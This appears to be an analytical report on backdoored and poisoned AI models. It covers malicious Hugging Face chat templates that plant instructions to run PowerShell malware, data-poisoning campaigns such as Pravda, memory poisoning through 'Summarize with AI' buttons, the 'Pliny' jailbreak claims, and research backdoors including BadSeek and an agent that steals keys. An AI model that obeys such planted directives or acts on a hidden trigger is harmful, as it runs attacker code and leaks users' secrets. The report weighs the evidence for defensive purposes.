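On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, an independent security researcher who publishes as Malspark, scanned all public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. The scan also examined 572,184 chat templates without running them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model*, 2026). The five malicious models came from two accounts and had a combined 2,428 downloads by the next day.

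The first account, Mir2k, was new. According to ThreatRoundup, it created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and had the names of models expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Both model files contained a Windows trojan called ollie after the weights, in a part of the file that programs for running models don't read. The files' templates were clean at first, so the trojan had no way to start.

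On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones add a system message in French that tells the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. If the user runs that line, it extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it. Mir2k changed the templates twice that day. The first version looked for the model file in one folder and the second searched more widely, so the attackers were apparently still fixing their method when Düzgün found it.

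Ollie can steal passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Someone who wanted only to demonstrate a weakness in templates would not need any of this.

Reports disagree about the upload dates. The summary in HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the two uploads to 14 and 16 November, while KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) and Faisal give 22 and 24 November. The later dates are almost certainly right, because they fit the date ThreatRoundup gives for the creation of the repositories and Düzgün's statement that the attackers switched on the template "days later".

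*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that chatting with the model does not infect anyone, because the user has to run the command. HeadTopics is therefore also wrong that the malware runs once a program loads the new template. Mir2k's template has no trigger either. It adds the same instruction to every conversation, so it is malicious but not a template backdoor.

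The second account, timdedid, did use a trigger. It published the same 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model under three names. When the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive instructing any agent that could use PowerShell to download a script from a hacked website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

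The attack needs a model that follows the directive and an agent that has permission to run such a command, so it can't download anything in an ordinary chat program without tools. Even with tools, it might often fail. When Fogel and colleagues tried to hijack agents through the template, Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, did what the attacker wanted in only 19% of triggered runs on one benchmark. "What is" is also such a common phrase that the backdoor goes off often, which gives the attacker more chances but also gives users more chances to notice something odd.

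### How much has anyone else confirmed?

The most useful outside check came from KIberblick, a German site about AI. On 29 November it queried Hugging Face's API and found that all five repositories had been disabled. It also found a copy of timdedid's model still available on Ollama's hub, with 173 downloads. The copy's SHA-256 hash, a value computed from a file's contents, matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file. This confirms that the file existed and had spread to a second hub. But KIberblick did not download the model, so it did not test what the file does.

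黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face removed the repositories after someone notified it. The removal suggests that Hugging Face took the finding seriously, but it doesn't confirm the detailed account of how the files work. That account still comes from one researcher, who was also presenting a new scanning tool, though others can check it using the published hashes and detection rules.

The number of victims is unknown. Düzgün's headline speaks of "2400+ Victims", though his text says that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people. KIberblick criticises the headline for this, and nobody has publicly confirmed a single infection. The figures for each model narrow it down a little:

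| Account | Downloads by 27 November | What a victim had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k (two models) | 1,946 | Run a command printed by the model |
| timdedid (three models) | 482 | Let an agent run commands, then use the trigger |

Many of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads may also have come before 26 November. Copies downloaded before then contain the trojan but not the instruction to print the command, and users would have had to download the model again to get that instruction. 黃 gives a total of 2,807 downloads before the removal. Some of the increase after Düzgün's post may have come from researchers examining the files.

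The scan could also have missed cases. It covered only public repositories on one hub, and the Ollama copy shows that poisoned models can be hosted elsewhere. An attacker who expects a scan can also disguise the trigger in the template, for example by encoding it. The count of five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, about one in 45,000, is therefore a minimum.

### A real trigger in readable text

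The five tests for a weight backdoor in the wild give different results for the two accounts and for the earlier finds.

| Find | Deliberate | Trigger | In the weights | Not a tester | Reached users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four templates flagged by Canary | Yes | Yes | No | Probably a tester | Unknown |
| Mir2k | Yes | No | No | Yes | Downloaded, no infection confirmed |
| timdedid | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Downloaded, no infection confirmed |

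Timdedid is the closest case to a backdoor with a trigger in a public model's weights. If Düzgün's analysis is right, an attacker placed a backdoor with a trigger in public models, and the case falls short only because the trigger is in the chat template rather than the weights. A tester could have written the same template, but would be unlikely to use a hacked website to deliver the script or to publish the model under three attractive names without a warning. MITRE's catalogue rates malicious chat templates as "Demonstrated", and this case is a good reason to change the rating to "Realized".

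Templates are readable, so users can check them before running the model. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template line by line with the one the model's maker published, which makes any added condition easy to see. This method requires an official template and produces false alarms when companies change templates for legitimate reasons. Users who distrust a template can also replace it and keep the model's weights.

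None of these searches would have found a backdoor in the weights. Hodgkinson's survey and the Canary tool did not examine the weights, and Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and data hidden around the weights.

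## Has anyone poisoned a learning system in use?

People have tried many times to poison AI systems that the public uses, and at least one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, visibly got worse. Nobody has shown that any of these attempts planted a trigger.

An attacker can alter a model's weights by poisoning its training data, without uploading a model. Many companies train their systems on what strangers write, click or submit, so someone who supplies enough misleading material may influence the next version. Reports of such campaigns usually document what someone fed to the system, but far fewer establish that the system learned from it.

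### Systems that learn from their users

Gmail users can mark a message as spam or not spam, and their reports help train the filter. Spammers can open accounts and file reports too. Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, says the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts at this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

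Bursztein calls this model skewing, because the spammers want to shift the filter's boundary between good and bad mail. If 1,000 real users mark an advert for fake pills as spam, but 5,000 accounts run by the spammer mark it as legitimate, a filter trained on the majority label will learn to let such adverts through.

Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts worked. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, running a new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and launching the new one only if it correctly sorts a fixed set of known messages. These checks should catch a filter that has become too lenient towards spam in general, but they would be much weaker against a backdoor, which ordinary test data doesn't reveal. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical poisoned intrusion detector that lets an attacker through whenever the attacker's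 traffic contains a hidden pattern, but Bursztein reports nothing like it at Gmail.

Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of poisoning, although the cause is less certain than most accounts suggest. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

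According to MITRE ATLAS, Tay used its conversations as training data, so when users made it say racist things with a "repeat after me" command, it began to use similar language with people who hadn't asked for it. But PCWorld reported at the time that Microsoft had not said how the attack worked, and that many people believed the "repeat after me" explanation.

Tay's tweets that merely echoed a user are not evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. Its unprompted insults are better evidence, but they could have come from a program that stored users' phrases and reused them without changing any weights. Hostile users clearly changed what Tay said to other people, but the public evidence doesn't establish which part of the system changed.

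The third case concerns ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. VirusTotal is a website that runs files through many antivirus programs and shares the results with security companies, some of which use them to train detectors. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that somebody had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time, according to a summary in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The uploader had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to turn one original into many "mutants".

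AVID writes that the mutants "would not always be executable", while MITRE ATLAS says that most wouldn't run. Several antivirus companies still began to classify them as part of the ransomware family. MITRE concludes that the mutants poisoned the dataset used to recognise this family.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence covers only the dataset. Existing detectors could have labelled the broken files as ransomware because they still resembled the original. Neither account describes a comparison of a detector's results before and after it trained on the mutants, which would be needed to show that the poisoning changed the detector. Neither account identifies the uploader or gives a motive, and somebody testing the rewriting tool could have left the same traces.

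Later laboratory work by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues supports the general idea. They added small malicious-looking patterns to harmless Android apps so that antivirus programs labelled the apps as malware, and showed how these false labels could poison a detector trained on them.

### Pro-Russian articles written for machines

The largest suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The Decoder counts 150 domains, with names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The sites have no search function, scrolling fails on many pages, and the translations contain obvious mistakes, which suggests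 that people aren't the main audience.

The American Sunlight Project calls this "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text in the hope that large language models will absorb it. The design of the sites is only indirect evidence of that aim, but John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, did tell Russian officials at a conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

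Text from a website can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model can learn it in training, which changes the weights and could put a backdoor in them. The chatbot can also search the web when somebody asks a question and give the pages it finds to the model to read. Live search doesn't change the weights, so it can't put a backdoor in them, and the company can keep the text out of later searches by blocking the website.

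The quotation from Dougan comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest. Riddle adds that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

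Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's reading. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three dealt with widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
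|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ more than sixfold on how often chatbots repeated falsehoods, but much less on how often they linked to Pravda. Different questions and chatbots explain some of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and of counting some answers as repetition when the chatbot had flagged the claim as false. NewsGuard's results have a separate category for debunked claims, so the second criticism may not explain much of the gap. This is hard to settle because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers.

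Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have written little. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's questions or the five obscure ones, and none were responses to the questions about well-known falsehoods. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim, and about two-thirds of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source.

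This is good evidence that most people will rarely see Pravda material in a chatbot, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, since a propagandist could exploit a data void by being the only one to write about a topic. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies almost everything that pro-Kremlin sources publish. However, copying that much would also fill many voids, whether or not Pravda intended it.

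Neither audit can show what the models learned in training. A link to a Pravda page usually means that the chatbot found it by live search, and Sadeghi and Blachez refer to "retrieved data". A repeated falsehood without a link could come from training or another pro-Kremlin site, or the model could have made it up. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, but Copilot gave nearly all the answers that linked to Pravda.

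NewsGuard's later results also suggest that search matters. The Ukrainian technology site Mezha reports that in August 2025, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's tests, up from 18% a year earlier. Sadeghi attributed the rise to chatbots using live search on questions they had once declined to answer. In 2026, NewsGuard found that Claude did worse than in May 2025, when it gave false information for only three of 45 prompts. These tests measure the answers users receive, so they don't show how the falsehoods reached the chatbots.

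### Looking for Pravda in the training data

The best attempt to examine training separately is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, which is still only about 0.002% of the two billion items in a single monthly release.

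A page in the archive may never end up in a model's training data, because developers remove duplicates and filter out poor material. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta that has been trained to continue text but not to act as a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could produce the rest. If the model continues almost word for word, it was very probably trained on that article.

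| Material | In Common Crawl | Could Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Not testable |
| Article by RT, Russian state media | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge websites, linked to China | Mostly pages without text | No |
| Press release on a Glassbridge site | Yes | Almost word for word |

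DFRLab couldn't test Pravda because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The notable result concerns one RT article from January 2023, which claimed that the United States ran biological laboratories in Ukraine. RT is a large broadcaster that other sites copy, so its article may have had many more chances to enter the training data than a typical Pravda page.

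Someone who wants to poison a model has to get past obstacles they often don't know exist. Llama could not reproduce Doppelgänger's articles, even though Common Crawl's archive held thousands of copies. The archive had saved empty pages from Glassbridge's websites because the sites load their text through a script that Common Crawl doesn't run.

DFRLab concludes that somebody has "already compromised" the training data of language models, and expects Pravda's material to skew future answers. Its tests support only the narrower claim that state propaganda can enter a large model's weights. A base model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims as fact. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt a model, but those documents shared a trigger phrase, and nobody has reported one in Pravda's articles.

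Some developers now filter out the network as a precaution. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports that its makers excluded Pravda's domains along with other sites under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics because Russian law suppresses opposing views, which would leave the web with one side of the argument even without a poisoning campaign.

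### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Businesses have found a simpler way to influence chatbots. Many AI assistants can save facts and preferences about a user for later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to write to this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

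Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, it found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for generating the buttons are marketed as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft collected these prompts from links in emails, so it has good evidence that companies tried the method. It doesn't report how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. Its story of a finance director who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

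The saved instruction is ordinary text that the assistant reads along with the user's question. Like the hidden instruction in a poisoned chat template, it doesn't change the weights, but it affects only one person's assistant and doesn't need a secret word to trigger it. A user who asks about investments might get a slanted answer because the company wants its name to appear when that topic comes up. Users can delete the instruction in their settings.

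### Artists and protesters

Some people poison training data to stop AI companies from using their work. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes changes to an image that people hardly notice but that cause a model trained on it to learn the features of something else. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs starts to draw cats when asked for a dog. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could damage an image generator's output for a single word.

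The word "dog" works a little like a trigger, since other requests may come out normally. But anyone might type it, and the artist wants the damage to be noticed so that companies stop taking pictures without permission. An attacker with a backdoor wants a trigger that ordinary users are unlikely to type, so that the backdoor stays hidden.

Artists have downloaded Nightshade hundreds of thousands of times, yet no company has publicly reported that it damaged a commercial image generator. Companies might keep such damage quiet. They can also keep using pictures collected before 2024 or remove altered ones. In 2025, other researchers presented LightShed, a tool that detected nearly all Nightshade images in their tests and could undo much of the alteration. Nightshade may still raise the cost of using artists' work without permission, which was its makers' stated purpose.

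Poison Fountain applies a similar idea to text. The Register reported in January 2026 that an anonymous group, some of whose members reportedly work for AI companies, was asking website owners to link to pages of poisoned data. The pages contain computer code with subtle mistakes, and the group hopes that crawlers collecting training data will follow the links. Even if they do, the code would still have to get past filters, and developers can test code by running it. There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has made any released model worse. If it did, the model would probably make more programming mistakes for everyone.

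### Did "Pliny" become a trigger?

One set of claims does involve a trigger. A pseudonymous writer called "Pliny the Liberator" has posted many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, on X and GitHub. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, people reported that typing "!Pliny" was enough to make it answer requests it would normally refuse. They suggested that Grok had trained on so many of Pliny's posts that the name alone worked as a jailbreak. A similar claim from earlier that year is that a DeepSeek model had learned to obey jailbreak text that Pliny had left on GitHub.

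If either claim were true, it would be the closest known case to a weight backdoor in the wild. But the public evidence consists mainly of examples of a model misbehaving after a prompt that used Pliny's name or text. The explanation that training on the posted jailbreaks caused this behaviour is unproven.

There are at least three other explanations. Grok might have answered the same requests without "!Pliny", in which case the word had no effect. Grok can also search X, so it could have looked up the name, found a jailbreak and followed it, without having learned it in training. Or Grok might have learned in training to associate Pliny with jailbreaks, and the name might have prompted it to comply. Nobody would have needed to plant a backdoor for that to happen.

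A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would turn off search and send the model many forbidden requests, some with Pliny's phrase, some with a made-up name in its place and some with neither. They could repeat the test on an older model whose training data ended before Pliny posted the text. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so outsiders could do most of this. Without such a comparison, a screenshot of a successful jailbreak is weak evidence of what caused it.

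Even a positive result would leave open whether the poisoning was deliberate, because someone who posts jailbreaks for other people to paste into chatbots leaves the same text online as someone who hopes models will train on it.

### Why most poisoners don't use a trigger

A secret trigger phrase would not have helped most of these campaigns, because a propagandist wants every reader to get the slanted answer and a company wants every customer to hear its name. The spammers would have benefited from a phrase that let only their own mail through, but as far as anyone has reported, they tried to weaken the whole filter instead.

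The table applies the five tests for a weight backdoor in the wild. "Not shown" means that the public evidence doesn't establish it.

| Case | Deliberate | Trigger | In the weights | Not a tester | Reached users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail spam reports | Yes | No | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| Tay | Yes | No | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| VirusTotal mutants | Probably | No | Not shown | Unknown | Not shown |
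| Pravda network | Probably | No | Not shown | Yes | Yes, through search |
| Recommendation poisoning | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Nightshade | Yes | No | Only in experiments | Yes | Not shown |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | No | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| "Pliny" jailbreaks | Unclear | Claimed | Not shown | Unclear | Yes, if the claims are true |

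## What have researchers shown by releasing backdoored models themselves?

Researchers have uploaded language models with deliberately altered weights to Hugging Face, most famously PoisonGPT in 2023 and BadSeek in 2025. Other teams have built backdoored models and described the results. This work is good evidence that one person can cheaply plant a backdoor in a model's weights, but poor evidence about what attackers do. Researchers have rarely tested whether strangers would adopt such a model.

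### PoisonGPT and the first man on the moon

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered a single fact in GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answers Yuri Gagarin. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from.

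They did not retrain the model. They used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the weight matrix $W$ of one layer as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads the words "first man who landed on the moon", that layer receives a vector $k^*$ representing the subject, and multiplying it by $W$ retrieves what the model has learned about him. ROME finds another vector, $v^*$, that leads the model to answer "Yuri Gagarin", and changes the matrix to

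$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,q^\top}{q^\top k^*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ now gives exactly $v^*$. For any other subject $k$, the result shifts in proportion to $q^\top k$. ROME sets $q$ to keep $q^\top k$ small on typical text, so most other answers stay the same.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on a benchmark called ToxiGen and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, so an edit to one fact about the moon should barely affect the score. The result supports their narrower point, that a hub screening uploads with a benchmark like this would let the model through. It doesn't show whether the edited model still gets related facts right, such as what Gagarin really did.

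They uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the real group's name. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct name, so an impostor has to use a misspelling. The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository.

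Hugging Face removed the model after Mithril had publicly admitted what it was, so the removal is not evidence that the hub's checks could have caught it. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but hadn't mentioned it. A Hugging Face spokeswoman described Mithril's framing as an advertisement, though she agreed that current methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

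Huynh told Vice he was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded the model knew about the alteration and wanted to study it. He had a reason to make the stunt look harmless, but he is probably right, because few people would type the misspelled name by accident and GPT-J was not a powerful model by 2023. PoisonGPT therefore showed that a public hub can host an altered model, but not that a misspelled name is enough to get people to use one.

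It also barely has a trigger. Anyone who asks about the first moon landing gets the wrong answer, and a user who knows the right one will notice. Huynh and Hardouin also imagined a state pushing a model to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard and hiding backdoors in the code the model writes, but their experiment didn't test anything like that.

### BadSeek and the instruction nobody wrote

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (sshh12, 2025) describes BadSeek, a backdoored model built to show that running a model offline is not a complete safeguard. In early 2025, many people worried about using the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and a common reply was that anyone could download the weights and run them offline. Doing so keeps conversations away from the model's maker, but it doesn't change what the maker trained the model to do. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) makes a similar objection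 to companies that feel safe because they run Chinese models on their own machines or with Western hosting firms.

BadSeek is an altered version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model for writing code. Of the network's many layers, sshh12 changed only the first. If $L$ is the original first layer, $s$ is an ordinary system instruction and $s'$ is the same instruction with a hostile sentence added, the training aimed for a new layer $L'$ with

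$$L'(s) \approx L(s')$$

From its second layer on, BadSeek computes as though the operator had written a hostile instruction. A poisoned chat template has much the same effect, but it leaves the instruction in readable text, while BadSeek's exists only as a change in the weights.

With this method, sshh12 made the model add a script from the domain sshh.io to web pages it wrote. In another example, the model was supposed to catch fraudulent email but declared any message from that domain safe. The email trigger is more useful to an attacker, who can choose the sender's address. Requests for web pages are so common that many users could notice the extra script, although sshh12 points out that an attacker could limit the behaviour to one specific system instruction.

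The training used fewer than 100 example instructions and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor. sshh12 calls the result "nearly identical" to the original model but gives no benchmark scores. Changing only one layer is a sensible way to preserve a model's abilities, but every later layer depends on the first one's output, so the claim needed testing.

The weights are on Hugging Face as badseek-v2, and sshh12 invited readers to look for the backdoor. Comparing them with Qwen's original weights shows which numbers changed but not what the change does, and a dishonest uploader could pass the change off as a small improvement. One obvious weakness is that BadSeek outputs the hostile instruction when asked to recite its instructions. sshh12 thinks more training would easily fix this but didn't demonstrate it.

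BadSeek reached many readers. The security writer Bruce Schneier linked to it as "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025). Featherless' *badseek-v2*, a page on a model-hosting service, openly labels it as backdoored. sshh12 gives no download count, and even a high one would reveal little about whether people are fooled by backdoored models, because anyone who downloads BadSeek can see that it is backdoored.

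### A model that attacks only one project

A common task triggers BadSeek's web-page backdoor, but a careful attacker would want a model that misbehaves only on the target's work. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada tried to build one for AISLE, a company that sells AI security software. The model was meant to fix security bugs in any project, but also insert a harmless line that prints "Hacked" when the code was from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

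Mada did this with five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, which had between 8 and 117 billion weights. Mada retrained them with LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it keeps each original weight matrix $W$ and learns only a small correction. The model then calculates with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices than $W$. Of the 2,500 training examples, 802 were kernel fixes with the extra line. Another 787 covered similar bugs in other C programs, including other operating systems, without the line. These 787 taught the models to react to Linux and not to C code in general.

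All five models got the same results:

| Test material | Prompts | Fixes with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel files used in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C programs and operating systems | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real fixes | 166 | 0% |

Mada reports that the models also fixed the bug correctly every time. The training cost about $30 and took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model.

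These numbers are striking, but the test was narrow. The 463 prompts on unseen material came from only four files. Mada says the result on these prompts held across nine parts of the kernel, but the four files belong to only four parts. The two examples in the post are functions of a few lines with generic names, and the file's location is the clearest sign that they are kernel code. Mada believes the models use both the location and the style of the code, but reports no test that separates the two. If the models rely mainly on location, they learned something simpler than how to recognise kernel code.

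Zero failures in 328 prompts outside the kernel is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%, so a programmer who used the model all day might eventually see the line appear in the wrong place. Mada tested the models on bug fixes much like those in the training data and ran no separate coding benchmark, so damage to their other abilities could have gone unnoticed.

Mada deliberately made the payload easy to spot. Mada argues that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone would approve the patch, which is plausible for a stray line that looks like debugging. But an attacker would want to insert a real vulnerability that a kernel reviewer would miss, which would be harder for a model than copying the same line each time. The experiment shows that a trigger can be a whole project, so a defender has no secret word to search for. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* had already used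 the year as a similar trigger. Mada's post doesn't mention a public upload of the five models.

### Stealing keys through a coding agent

A backdoored model running in an agent can act directly, without needing a person to use the text it writes. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, can also run on models from other makers, including ones a user downloaded from Hugging Face. In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published a test of what a poisoned model could do in Codex CLI.

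In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that ProjectDiscovery retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for under $50, using a public dataset of 113,000 tool-use conversations. The model behaved normally until it read the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot". It then called a tool that fetched a script from a page the researchers controlled. The script uploaded private keys and password files from the agent's working folder.

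The flaw was in the model, not in Codex CLI, which passed on the model's request as it would any other. The test is better evidence of the danger than one in which a model only prints a suspicious command, because the full attack ran, from trigger to stolen files. But the researchers supplied the model, set up the agent and typed the trigger phrase themselves. A real attacker would have to get that phrase into the victim's conversation, perhaps by hiding it in a document the agent reads.

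The training changed about 43 million parameters, equal to 0.6% of the model's size. slabb writes that the backdoor was concentrated in the later layers, but setting the changes in those layers to zero reduced its success rate only from 100% to 77%, so a defender could not remove it by cutting out one suspicious part.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar theft of passwords with a different kind of trigger, the request "summarize today's meetings". An office worker might type this any morning, so the attacker wouldn't need to deliver the trigger. However, testers might also type it and discover the backdoor.

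Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* covers work by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The article calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. A model that writes vulnerable code for everyone is dangerous, but ordinary code checks have a better chance of exposing it than one that does so only when triggered. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss the threat to coding agents, including how poisoned datasets and models can lead to attackers running code on a user's machine.

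### BadBone waits for the user to customise the model

*BadBone* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on image classifiers. The backdoor stays inactive until a user has adapted the downloaded model, so it evades scans done before then.

The attack targets people who use visual prompt learning, which adapts a large image model to a new task with little compute and without changing its weights. The user trains a pattern of pixels, called the visual prompt, and adds it to every image. A label mapping then translates the model's old categories into the new ones. For example, a model trained on everyday objects might sort medical scans, with its output "cat" standing for "healthy".

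The backdoor activates only when an image has both the visual prompt and the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch in a corner. If either is missing, the model answers normally. The attacker can't know exactly which prompt the user will train, so they have to guess the task and prepare the model with similar data.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the trigger worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests after customisation. Before customisation, it worked 0.10% of the time in one test, exactly as often as on a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. The researchers tried six published defences on the poisoned models, with these results for five of them:

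| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Works backwards to a likely trigger | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for suspicious effects | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Judges a model by its answers to chosen inputs | Caught the larger models, missed most of the others |
| CLP | Removes parts that react too strongly to small changes | Suppressed the backdoor but ruined the model |
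| D-BR | Tries to make the model unlearn the backdoor | Left the backdoor in place |

The first two failures are weaker evidence against the tools than they seem, because both tools search for a trigger that works by itself, and this model has none before customisation. An obvious precaution is to scan the model again with the visual prompt in place, but Help Net Security doesn't report how the tools perform then. The researchers suggest new checks that test the prompt and the trigger separately.

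The attack also fails if the user adapts the model in some other way or ignores the label mapping that the supplier recommends. In one case where the attacker's practice data differed too much from the real task, the trigger still worked, but the customised model was nearly useless and a user would have rejected it. An attacker who sells models to known clients could guess their tasks much better than a stranger who uploads a file to a hub. The team released its code. Help Net Security says that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

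### 54 apps that somebody could have altered

One study did use products that the public had installed. Yuanchun Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research searched Google Play for Android apps that contain neural networks. They found 54 that were vulnerable to a backdoor, including some with a role in safety, according to PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps*, a copy of the entry in MITRE's catalogue.

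They had no access to the apps' training data and didn't retrain the models. They took each model out of its app and attached a second, small network $d$ that looks for a trigger in the camera image. If $F$ is the original model and $t$ is the attacker's answer, the altered model computes

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } d(x) \text{ detects the trigger} \\ F(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

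The attacker can train the detector with only a general collection of images and a few photographs of the trigger. The original model still handles everything else, so its accuracy falls only when the detector raises a false alarm. The researchers put the altered model back into the app and checked that the app didn't crash and the detector worked.

"Vulnerable" here means that the researchers could alter the app, not that they found it already altered. They didn't distribute their altered versions. An attacker would have to get people to install a modified app, and anyone who can do that can usually put ordinary malware in it. The backdoor is in the model's architecture rather than the original weights. MITRE classes the study as an exercise.

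### "Already happened in the wild"

People sometimes cite demonstrations like these as real incidents. Mada writes of hidden triggers in models that "it has already happened in the wild", then gives PoisonGPT as the example.

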